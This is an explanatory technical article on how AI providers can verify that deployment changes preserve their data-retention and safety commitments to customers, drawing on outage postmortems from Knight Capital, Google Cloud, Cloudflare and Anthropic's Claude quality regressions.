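# Verifying that AI deployment changes preserve data and safety commitments to customers

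## What AI providers promise customers, and how a change can break a promise

AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft run large language models in data centres and sell access to them. A bank, hospital or ministry that buys access sends text to the provider's machines and gets an answer back, but it cannot see what happens to the text in between. It relies on the provider's commitments, which are promises about data or safety made in a contract, a policy or a published safety framework. Typically the provider promises not to keep the text or train on it, and to run certain safeguards on every request.

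Providers also change their systems constantly. A deployment change is any change to production, the live system that serves customers. It may be a new model, new code, a changed setting, a different rule for routing requests or an edited system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text). Engineers often make these changes to improve speed, cut costs or add a feature, and any of them can break a commitment without causing a visible error. The provider has to find out whether a change broke any commitments, then give customers, who cannot inspect the system, some reason to believe the answer.

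### Promises about data

The promise about training is the simplest. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promises not to use customer content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. OpenAI repeats this promise on its policy page *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, which covers the business versions of ChatGPT and the API (the interface that a customer's own software uses to call a model).

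By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. Customers with stricter needs can apply for zero data retention (ZDR). In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it "does not retain their prompts or model responses after a request is processed". A footnote makes an exception for images that OpenAI's scanner flags as apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images for manual review, even when they come from ZDR customers, because the law obliges it to report such material.

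The promise therefore covers only certain customers, certain content and certain routes into the system. OpenAI can keep an image that the scanner flagged, but keeping one for some other reason is a breach. Anthropic makes different exceptions. According to its *API and data retention*, the company may keep a ZDR customer's inputs and outputs for up to two years if it has flagged them as a violation of its usage policy. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR agreements. Because ZDR means somewhat different things at the two companies, a test written for one would give wrong results at the other.

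Providers usually make separate promises about where they store data and where they process it. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose among ten regions for stored data, but for seven of them it does not promise to run the model in the same region. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, sells a "Global" deployment type that keeps stored data in the customer's chosen geography but may process prompts in any geography where Microsoft has deployed the model. A customer who picks the wrong deployment type may fail to meet its regulator's expectations even if Microsoft does what its documentation describes.

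Providers also limit which of their employees may read customer text. At Microsoft, human reviewers can open prompts only after the abuse-monitoring system has flagged them or linked them to a suspicious pattern, and reviewers need a manager's approval for each period of access. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read conversations by default for the models whose traffic the company retains, but a small group of approved reviewers can access them through a controlled route, and a tamper-proof log records every access.

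These promises are spread across several documents. Where personal data is involved, OpenAI's services agreement incorporates a data processing agreement, the contract that governs how one company handles personal data on behalf of another. In the version in force since January 2026, OpenAI agrees to process such data only on the customer's documented instructions, which include the customer's choices in OpenAI's configuration tools. A retention setting on a dashboard therefore has contractual force. OpenAI also warrants in the services agreement that its services will conform "in all material respects" with their documentation, which gives some legal weight to the technical pages that list what each feature stores. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, those terms prevail over the customer's agreement wherever the two conflict. Checking a change against OpenAI's commitments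 therefore requires reading all these documents, which the company revises on different dates.

### Promises about safety

Safety commitments concern what a model may help people do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used separate models, called classifiers, to check inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

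The commitment behind it comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic describes that policy as voluntary. Since December 2025 it has also published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models. Anthropic publishes details about particular models in system cards, released with each new model family, and in risk reports every three to six months. These documents are meant for the public as well as paying customers, unlike a data processing agreement.

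Anthropic expects people to discover new ways around its classifiers, so it cannot promise that no dangerous answer will ever get through. It can promise that the classifiers will check every request they are supposed to check. A request that never reaches the classifier breaks that promise, while a dangerous answer that the classifier misses is a weakness in the safeguard. When a deployment changes, only the broken promise can be tested for with a yes-or-no check.

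### The path of one request

Suppose a law firm with a ZDR agreement asks a model to summarise a contract. The path below is simplified, and providers arrange and name the parts differently.

The firm's program, called the client, first sends the request to a surface, which is one route by which people reach a model, such as an app, a developer interface, a cloud partner or an internal tool. Data commitments depend on the surface. Anthropic's ZDR covers its main developer interface but not the web console where developers try out prompts, or the ordinary chat product in its Enterprise plan. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock fall under Amazon's data terms. Commitments can also differ between features of the same interface. OpenAI's file, batch and conversation functions may keep content until someone deletes it, even for a customer with ZDR switched on.

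The gateway then checks the firm's credentials and looks up its settings. OpenAI's customers can switch on ZDR for a whole organisation and then let each project inherit that setting, choose its own, or select "None", which disables the control. Anthropic enables ZDR one organisation at a time, and a new organisation under the same account starts without it. A gateway can also refuse requests that would fall outside an agreement. Anthropic returns an error when an organisation set up under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, tries to use an uncovered feature. With ZDR, it leaves the decision to the customer and describes using an uncovered feature as "a choice to step outside your ZDR arrangement".

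A router then picks the model and the machines. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its router sends conversations with signs of acute distress to particular models. Routing can affect data retention as well as safety, because OpenAI reserves the right, with written notice, to make some models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers. If a provider's software chooses models automatically, a new routing rule could send a request to a model with different retention terms.

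The model now computes its answer. To save work on repeated prompts, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results on the local machine for up to 24 hours, a limit it documents as compatible with ZDR. Classifiers scan the prompt and the answer, usually before the customer sees anything. Logging software records that the request took place but must leave out the content for ZDR customers.

Finally, a developer can ask OpenAI to save a response by setting a parameter called "store" to true. For ZDR customers, OpenAI treats the parameter as false whatever the request contains, and its promise to them depends on this override. Suppose an engineer rewrote this part of the system and left the override out. The law firm's program, which has always sent "true", would get the same summary at the same speed, but OpenAI would now hold a copy of the contract.

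### Settings, flags and broken checks

Much of what matters along this path is configuration, the settings that change how software behaves without changing its code. A feature flag is a setting that turns a behaviour on or off while the software runs, often for chosen users. Engineers can use a flag to try a new logging service on one customer in a hundred and switch it off within seconds. But two customers can then send identical requests to the same code and have their data treated differently. Ten independent flags give 1,024 possible combinations, and a test suite may cover only a few.

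Engineers must also choose whether a system lets requests through when a check breaks (failing open) or stops them (failing closed). Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that fails open. If the filter on Azure's OpenAI models is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response carries code 200, the ordinary web code for success, and the only sign of trouble is an error message in a field that reports filter results. Microsoft advises developers to check for that message, which an application will miss if it reads only the answer.

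A filter that fails open lets answers through unscreened when it is down, but it keeps the service running. If it failed closed, its outage would stop the whole service. Whether failing open breaks a commitment depends on what the provider promised. Microsoft tells its customers about this gap in screening, but a provider that had promised to screen every output would break that promise with the first unscreened answer.

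### When a change preserves a commitment

Engineers use the word invariant for a statement that must hold for every request, before and after any change. A commitment can be written as one. Let S be the set of requests within its scope, and let K(r) mean that the provider kept the promise for request r. The commitment is then

for every r in S, K(r) holds.

A deployment change preserves the commitment if this statement is still true on every path the new system can take to handle a request in S. These include rare paths that involve retries, backup machines, unusual combinations of flags, or component failures.

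This standard differs from keeping the service's behaviour unchanged. A new model may answer every question differently and still preserve every data commitment, while the missing override in the law firm's case breaks a commitment without changing any answer. The set S can also grow when a provider opens a new surface, which may bring into scope requests that no existing test covers.

Ordinary testing is weak evidence that a promise holds on "every path". Suppose a change sends one request in 10,000 down a path that wrongly stores the text. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen requests would miss the fault about nine times in ten, yet a service with ten million requests a day would wrongly store the text of a thousand of them daily. Some faults also break a promise only after a delay. Suppose a provider promises to delete logs after 30 days, and a change makes the system write new logs to a place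 the deletion job does not reach. The job still deletes the older logs on time, so no log is overdue until day 31. By then, engineers have long finished watching the staged rollout, in which they release a change to a small share of machines or users first.

### Why nobody notices

Operators of online services watch for errors, slow responses and machines running out of capacity. A request that the system wrongly stored or never screened causes none of these. Removing a safeguard may even shorten response times, since a skipped classifier adds no delay. To detect these faults, operators have to build a measurement for the particular promise, such as a comparison between the number of answers served and the number of classifier results recorded.

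Customers can see even less. Microsoft customers approved to turn off storage for abuse monitoring can confirm that it is off by checking that the "ContentLogging" attribute is set to "false". OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes logs that record changes to a customer's own organisation settings. These checks can help customers catch a colleague's mistaken change to a setting, but they would not reveal a fault that makes the provider's code ignore a correct setting.

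Contract law does not fill the gap on its own. OpenAI agrees to notify customers of a personal data breach "without undue delay after becoming aware" of it, so an undetected breach triggers no duty to notify. The agreement defines a breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration, destruction or unauthorised disclosure of data, or to unauthorised access. Text kept too long on a secure server arguably falls outside that definition.

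Tetali, the leader of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and remote attestation give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Remote attestation is cryptographic evidence, rooted in hardware, of which software a machine is running. Evidence about one version of the software does not carry over to the next, and the talk lists software updates among the unsolved challenges.

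### Accidents and changed terms

A provider can also decide to promise less. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who otherwise had zero data retention (ZDR). In November it opened a public beta that combines ZDR with misuse detection, described in *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (Anthropic, 2026). When a provider deliberately changes a promise rather than accidentally breaking it, the dispute becomes whether customers had fair notice and a real alternative.

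A change to a provider's terms can also require a change to its software. Anthropic told its direct API customers that they could turn on retention for the workspaces where they wanted the new models, and that their other workspaces would keep zero data retention (ZDR). The software that introduced the new retention rule had to preserve the commitment to keep ZDR in those other workspaces.

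## Staged rollout and its limits: Knight Capital, Google Cloud and Cloudflare

Large online services use staged rollouts to catch bad changes while only a few machines or users have them. This method catches many changes that make a service slow or faulty, but it is much less likely to catch one that breaks a commitment to customers without causing obvious faults. Failures at Knight Capital, Google and Cloudflare help explain why, although all of them were breakdowns that people noticed quickly.

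### The steps of a rollout

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, defines the canary as the part of a service that receives a change and the control as the part that does not.

1. Engineers put the change on the canary, which might be 1% of machines or customers.
2. Monitoring software compares the canary with the control over the same period. Comparing the whole service before and after the change is riskier, because traffic may have shifted for an unrelated reason.
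3. The engineers wait until the canary has handled a representative sample of traffic. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at a quiet hour can miss them.
4. If the two groups look alike, the engineers widen the release in steps until it covers everyone.
5. If the canary does worse, software restores the old version, which engineers call automatic rollback.
6. For emergencies, engineers also build an off switch, or kill switch, which disables one feature everywhere without replacing the whole program.

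Suppose a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it handles. If engineers send it 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail before they detect the fault.

Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, automates the decision to continue or stop a rollout. *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) describes software that measures, for example, what share of requests returned error code 500 (a general server failure) over ten minutes. If the new code pushes that share past a limit, which a team might set at 0.1%, the software restores the old code without waiting for a person. Cloudflare's engineers also replay measurements from past incidents to see how fast the software would have reacted.

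This kind of rollout catches only the problems its measurements cover. Google recommends choosing perhaps a dozen measurements at most, starting with those that best indicate problems users can perceive, because a long list takes a lot of work to maintain and noisy alarms lead operators to ignore the whole process. Users cannot perceive a wrongly stored prompt, so measurements chosen this way would miss a change that copied ZDR customers' prompts into a log. They can also miss a change that makes a model's answers somewhat worse, as Claude's users found in 2025 and 2026.

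### Knight Capital: old code behind a reused flag

Knight Capital Americas was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million on trades that a faulty software release triggered in about 45 minutes. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US share-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

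Knight's order router took a customer's "parent" order, split it into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. To join a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote new code for the router and reused an old flag to switch it on. The flag had once activated a feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never removed. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and did not retest the feature. The router therefore still contained code that would send orders without end if anything called it.

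Knight staged the release, installing the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. The exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, so presumably no live orders carried the flag during the staging.

When those orders arrived, seven servers handled them correctly, but the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth. The router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight's engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. A rollback is safe only if the old version can handle the requests still arriving. Orders carrying the flag were still coming in, so those seven servers began running Power Peg too.

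Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". The emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the incident. It also faulted Knight for lacking an adequate control on the router's output, such as comparing the orders leaving it with those entering it. Comparing answers served with classifier results is a similar control, and it works whatever the cause of the fault. The SEC also criticised Knight's response to earlier mishaps. In October 2011 a trading desk had used leftover test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million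 (SEC, 2013) and to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and released software.

### Google Cloud: a path that no request had taken

Google's failure began with a release that passed every stage of its rollout. Google Cloud runs a program called Service Control, which checks incoming requests against policies such as quotas, the limits on how much a customer may use. On 29 May 2025 Google added extra quota checks to the program and released them region by region. The new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so the rollout tested the program only while the new code was idle.

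Two weeks later, on 12 June at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, an automated update added a policy record with some blank fields. Google's database copied the record around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use a value that did not exist, and crashed, then restarted and crashed again. Google described this sequence in its final incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted in full on its status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

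The engineers had built an off switch into the new code, and it worked. They identified the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25 and finished applying it within 40. Recovery took longer in the largest regions, up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one, because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database.

In its preliminary report, Google (2025) said the incident lasted three hours and listed more than 70 affected cloud products, including the Vertex Gemini API, through which businesses call Google's Gemini models. One AI service, Vertex AI Online Prediction, did not fully recover until 18:18, about seven and a half hours after the start, according to the updates collected in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). Google's public status page was down for nearly the first hour. Some customers also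 ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost that too.

Google seems a little too confident in writing that it would have caught the fault in staging if it had put the feature behind a flag. A flag would have let engineers switch on the new checks for internal projects first, but the crash also needed a record with blank fields. Unless a test project happened to have one, the feature could still have passed. Google's promise to spread data that it copies worldwide in increments, with enough time to detect problems, addresses this more directly. The final report gives no dates for any of the remedies.

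Google also promised to make Service Control fail open. This carries little risk for a quota check, since the worst likely result is that some customers briefly exceed their limits. An AI provider needs a safer fallback for a check that enforces a commitment, but that fallback need not stop the service. For example, a gateway that cannot read a customer's retention setting could answer the request and store nothing. The provider would lose some abuse-monitoring logs but keep its promise to ZDR customers.

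### Cloudflare: two changes that reached every machine

Five months later, Cloudflare had two outages in under three weeks. Its chief executive traced the first, on the day it happened, to a change in database permissions (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

Cloudflare gives each request a bot score, an estimate of whether a person or a program sent it, and customers write rules to block low-scoring traffic. The model that produces the score needs a file listing its features, the traits of a request used to calculate the score. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to all its machines to respond quickly to new kinds of bot. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the database's permissions so that accounts could see a second set of tables. The query did not specify which set to read, so it began returning results from both.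 The file normally listed about 60 features, and the duplicates pushed it past a limit of 200 that engineers had set to reserve memory. On machines with the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, the oversized file caused a crash and visitors got error pages.

Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, one part of the database at a time, but the file that the database produced went to the whole network at once. The gradual change made diagnosis harder because only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so the network could fail, recover five minutes later and fail again. Staff suspected an attack, and the suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down by coincidence. They had a good file in place by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and all systems were normal by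 17:06.

Customers on the older proxy saw no errors, but every request to their sites received a bot score of zero. Any customer with a rule to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors, while customers who did not use the score noticed nothing. A monitor that counted HTTP 500 errors would have rated the older proxy healthy. Of the failures in these incidents, this one is closest to a broken safety commitment at an AI provider, because the check appeared to run but gave the wrong result. Blocked visitors may at least complain. If the faulty score had been high instead of zero, the rules would have let bots in, and site owners would have had less reason to look.

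The second outage, on 5 December, began with an urgent security fix. Cloudflare was increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers released this change gradually, and during the rollout they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off with a second change, using a system that updates every server within seconds.

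They turned it off with a kill switch that Cloudflare had used many times, but never on an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules. The older proxy skipped the rule as intended, then looked for the results the rule would have produced. Finding none, it returned 500 errors. The bug had been in the code for years. It affected customers who were on the older proxy and used a particular set of Cloudflare's rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic Cloudflare served. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident within three minutes, and they restored service after about 25.

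The engineers rolled out the change they considered risky in stages, but released the one they considered harmless all at once. Using an off switch is also a deployment change, and the switch needs to be tested on each kind of rule it can disable. An AI provider that can switch off a logging feature or a classifier in an emergency should find out beforehand how doing so affects a ZDR customer's requests.

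### What Cloudflare did afterwards

After the December outage, Cloudflare said that the changes it had promised in November would have helped, but that it had not finished them. On 19 December it published a plan with an end-of-March deadline, and on 1 May 2026 it announced that the work was complete. Both documents appear in Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026).

The main addition is a tool called Snapstone, which packages configuration changes and releases them gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback, as Cloudflare already did for code. The company says this now applies "in most cases". When a machine receives a file it cannot read, it now keeps using the last good version where possible, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. Otherwise, it fails open or closed according to what the product's team has decided in advance, and bot scoring fails open.

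Failing stale, or falling back to the last good version, can break a commitment that changed after that version. Suppose a hospital switches on zero data retention (ZDR) at noon, but a machine rejects the new settings file and falls back to the morning's file. The machine will then store the hospital's prompts.

The repair programme also caused an outage. On 20 February 2026 Cloudflare tried to automate the manual removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to announce. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new cleanup job was meant to request only the addresses awaiting deletion, but left the value of that setting empty. The server treated this as a request for all the addresses, and the job began deleting them. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, before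 an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. The other three quarters stayed online because the job worked through the list gradually. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not the job running on its own.

Stopping the job did not bring the addresses back. The incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, and engineers spent most of that time restoring settings. About 300 blocks needed manual work because a software bug had removed their configuration from Cloudflare's machines. Rollback has the same weakness with data commitments. It can stop a service from storing more prompts, but prompts already stored remain in logs and backups until someone finds and deletes them.

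### How much a clean canary proves

Suppose a canary handles n requests and engineers find no breach. If the true breach rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean requests, the breach rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At a service with ten million requests a day, lowering that upper bound to one breach a day would take 30 million clean requests, or three days of traffic. A commitment covers every request, and sampling cannot show that every request will comply. A proof made before release could, which is why policy as code is attractive. Policy as code is the practice of writing rules in a formal language that software can check.

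The bound also assumes that engineers would see a breach if one occurred. If their monitoring detects only a share d of breaches, the bound becomes roughly 3/(dn). With d at 1%, the same 3,000 clean requests are compatible with a breach rate of about 10%. If the monitoring counts only errors and delays, d is zero for wrongly stored text, and a clean canary of any size gives no evidence about whether text was wrongly stored.

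Some requests also provide more information than others. Suppose a canary handles a million requests, and one in a thousand comes from a ZDR customer. The bound for all traffic is 3 in a million. But only about 1,000 requests could have broken the ZDR promise, so the bound for that promise is 3 in 1,000. Even that bound is optimistic if most of the 1,000 requests came from one customer, because they would share the same settings and probably followed the same path through the system.

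The canary may contain no ZDR customers at all. Suppose a provider has 40 of them and draws 1% of its customers at random. Each has a 99% chance of staying out of the canary, so the chance that all 40 stay out is 0.99^40, or about 67%. The odds improve as the rollout widens, but slowly for rare combinations, such as a feature that only 3 of the 40 use:

| Share of customers in the canary | Chance it includes none of the 40 ZDR customers | Chance it includes none of the 3 using the feature |
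|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 97% |
| 5% | 13% | 86% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 73% |
| 50% | almost 0% | 12.5% |

If the provider samples individual requests instead of customers, the canary will almost certainly include requests from any ZDR customer that sends thousands a day, but it can still miss customers with little traffic.

Companies rarely choose the first group at random. Cloudflare releases software to its own employees first and then to growing shares of its customers, starting with free users. This order helps protect the customers who would lose most from an outage. But employees and free users are unlikely to have negotiated special data terms, so an AI provider that copied the order would test its strictest promises last, after the release had already reached most users and the engineers had begun to trust it.

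### Canaries that test a promise

One remedy is a stratified sample. The provider groups customers by contract type and picks some from each group, so that every stage includes ZDR customers, health-care customers and customers who chose a particular storage region. The sample should also cover each surface, because the same contract can depend on different code in an app and in a developer interface. The provider then calculates the 3/n bound separately for each group. The drawback is that customers with strict terms, who usually have the most sensitive data, will be among the first affected by a bad change.

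Test accounts avoid that problem. The provider creates accounts with the same settings as real ZDR customers and sends prompts that each contain a unique random string. It then searches every place the system could write text. If even one string turns up anywhere that the provider's documented exceptions do not allow, the provider stops the release, without needing to compare error rates. Google suggests a similar check for web pages, in which software requests a particular address from outside and engineers add the result to the canary's measurements.

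The search has to include places that engineers do not think of as storage, such as error reports. Prince reported that, during the November outage, Cloudflare's debugging software automatically attached so much extra information to unhandled errors that it slowed the network. At an AI provider, such information could include a customer's prompt, so the test accounts should also send requests that make the software fail.

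The provider also needs to check the search itself. It can send similar strings from an ordinary account without ZDR, and these should appear in the abuse-monitoring logs. If the search misses them, its failure to find the ZDR strings is not evidence that those strings weren't stored. Even a working search can miss text that the system has compressed, encrypted or summarised, and it covers only the stores that engineers know about. Test accounts can also mislead if the provider's flags classify them as internal users and route their requests differently.

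These tests have to keep running after the rollout ends. Google's faulty code went unused for two weeks after its release, and a longer wait would not have exposed the fault, because a later change to data triggered it. Engineers should repeat the tests whenever the code, a setting or a policy record changes. For a promise to delete text after 30 days, they also need to search for the text again on day 31.

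## Claude's quality regressions of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, and again in March and April 2026, Anthropic made changes that lowered the quality of Claude's answers, and took weeks to find the causes. Each time it published a postmortem, a written account of an incident, its causes and the remedies. The two documents are the fullest public record of how an AI lab's checks failed to catch problems caused by its own changes.

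Neither postmortem reports a breach of data terms. But the faults came from changes to routing rules, performance settings, stored conversation history and a system prompt, and a provider relies on the same parts of the system to keep its commitments. Users could see that something was wrong and complain, but a customer can't tell when a prompt has been wrongly stored.

### Three faults in August 2025

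Anthropic offers Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and runs it on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. It wants the answers to be equally good everywhere, so engineers have to check each change on every platform. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three overlapping faults.

The routing fault began on 5 August, when the router started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up those servers for an upcoming version of the model that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The servers answered short requests less well, for reasons McAllister does not give. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the rules that spread traffic across machines, and this sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August,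 the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The fault affected users and platforms unevenly, which these averages don't show. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. On Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September.

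On 25 August, Anthropic released a faulty setting to its servers that use Google's TPU chips. When the models were choosing the next token, the setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious errors appeared in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) reproduces an early public notice in which Anthropic blamed a rollout of the software that runs its models and said it had rolled this back for Opus 4.1. If this was the same fault, as the dates suggest, Sonnet 4 still had it for five days after engineers had removed it from Opus 4.1.

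The third fault was in how the servers chose the next token. They normally keep the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and pick at random from those. A model is too big for one chip, so ranking the tokens means comparing results from many chips, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to do it. The method failed through a sequence of repairs:

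1. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes lost the most probable token. Parts of the program stored the probabilities with different precision and could disagree about which was highest. For example, 0.4012 and 0.4009 become the same number in the 16-bit format Anthropic used, but remain different in 32 bits. The engineers added a workaround.
2. In late August 2025, they rewrote this code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. McAllister dates the release to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.
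3. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. It did so only for certain model settings and certain batch sizes, meaning the number of requests a server handled together.

Suppose Claude is completing the sentence "The capital of France is", and "Paris" has a probability of 0.97. If the ranking omits "Paris", the server has to pick from the tokens that share the other 0.03.

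Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thought it probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Engineers rolled back the release for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. They never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but rolled back the release there too. Anthropic then switched to an exact ranking method, which was slightly slower. McAllister doesn't say what share of traffic was affected by this fault or by the stray characters.

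### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic relied heavily on evaluations, which are sets of tasks with scored answers. These did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes a faulty line of code and then corrects it can still pass the task, although a person watching would see the mistake.

Each fault also produced different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates, so together the reports looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic had no clear way to match them with recent changes, and engineers did not immediately suspect a routine load-balancing change.

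The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its outputs, so a person had to judge them. Hearn is right about the token-ranking fault, because even an approximate ranking must keep the most probable token and software can check that, although the test would have to try many batch sizes. A unit test on each server would not have caught the misrouted requests, because the long-context servers were working as configured.

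### When privacy slows the search for a fault

Anthropic's privacy controls also slowed the investigation. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it limits how and when engineers can see users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore could not examine the faulty exchanges they needed to find or reproduce a bug.

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists debugging and repairing errors among the company's uses of personal data, so the obstacle seems to have been the internal access controls, which are stricter than the policy requires. Investigating errors is harder under ZDR. The provider should have no stored conversation to open, even with the customer's permission, so a customer who reports a bad answer may have to supply the prompt again.

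Loosening the controls during an incident would speed up debugging but put the data commitment at risk. An engineer investigating a fault may want to log full prompts for an hour. That logging is itself a deployment change, made under pressure, and it could easily capture text the provider has promised customers not to keep.

Engineers can find some faults without reading anyone's text. Software could have detected the misrouted requests using only the length of each request and the type of server that answered it. A count of mismatches could have exposed the fault in early August, when it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A program could also check answers for unexpected alphabets and record only how many contained them. Neither method would help much with a complaint that Claude had become forgetful, because an engineer would need to read the conversation to investigate it.

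Anthropic can also send its own test prompts through the live system, since these contain no customer data. McAllister promises to run evaluations continuously on production systems and to build better tools for investigating user feedback without sacrificing privacy. The conflict remains for faults that the test prompts don't trigger.

### How small a decline can a test detect?

Anthropic fixed the next two publicly reported faults much faster. A small fraction of Haiku 4.5's answers became worse at 3 p.m. Pacific time on 3 November 2025, and engineers released a fix at 10:45 the next morning, according to the official notice copied in IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025). The notice does not explain how Anthropic found the fault, so it is unclear whether the new evaluations helped. On 26 January 2026, a change introduced a fault into Claude Code's harness, the software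 that gives the model its instructions and tools. The team reversed the change two days later, according to a post by Thariq, a team member, on the forum Hacker News.

The discussion in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* concerned MarginLab, an outside tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. One user, qwesr123, pointed to a statistically significant fall of about 4% over the previous month. The two-day harness fault alone could hardly have caused a monthly fall of that size. A co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, warned that running 50 tasks once a day gives noisy results and suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

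*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's thresholds for treating a change as more than chance:

| Tasks | Change needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 13.8 |
| 350 | 4.8 |
| 1,400 | 2.3 |

Precision improves slowly because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Suppose engineers test the old and new versions on separate sets of n tasks, and each version solves a share p. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

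√(2p(1 − p)/n).

With p at 0.5, each version needs about 2,100 tasks for a drop of three percentage points to reach the usual 95% threshold. Even then, the test would miss a real drop of that size about half the time. Giving both versions the same tasks helps, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. Such small declines mattered in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic found that an edit to Claude Code's instructions had lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%.

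### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, Anthropic attributed weeks of complaints to three product changes. Together, these changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building similar agents) and Claude Cowork (an agent for general office work).

| Change | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
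|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

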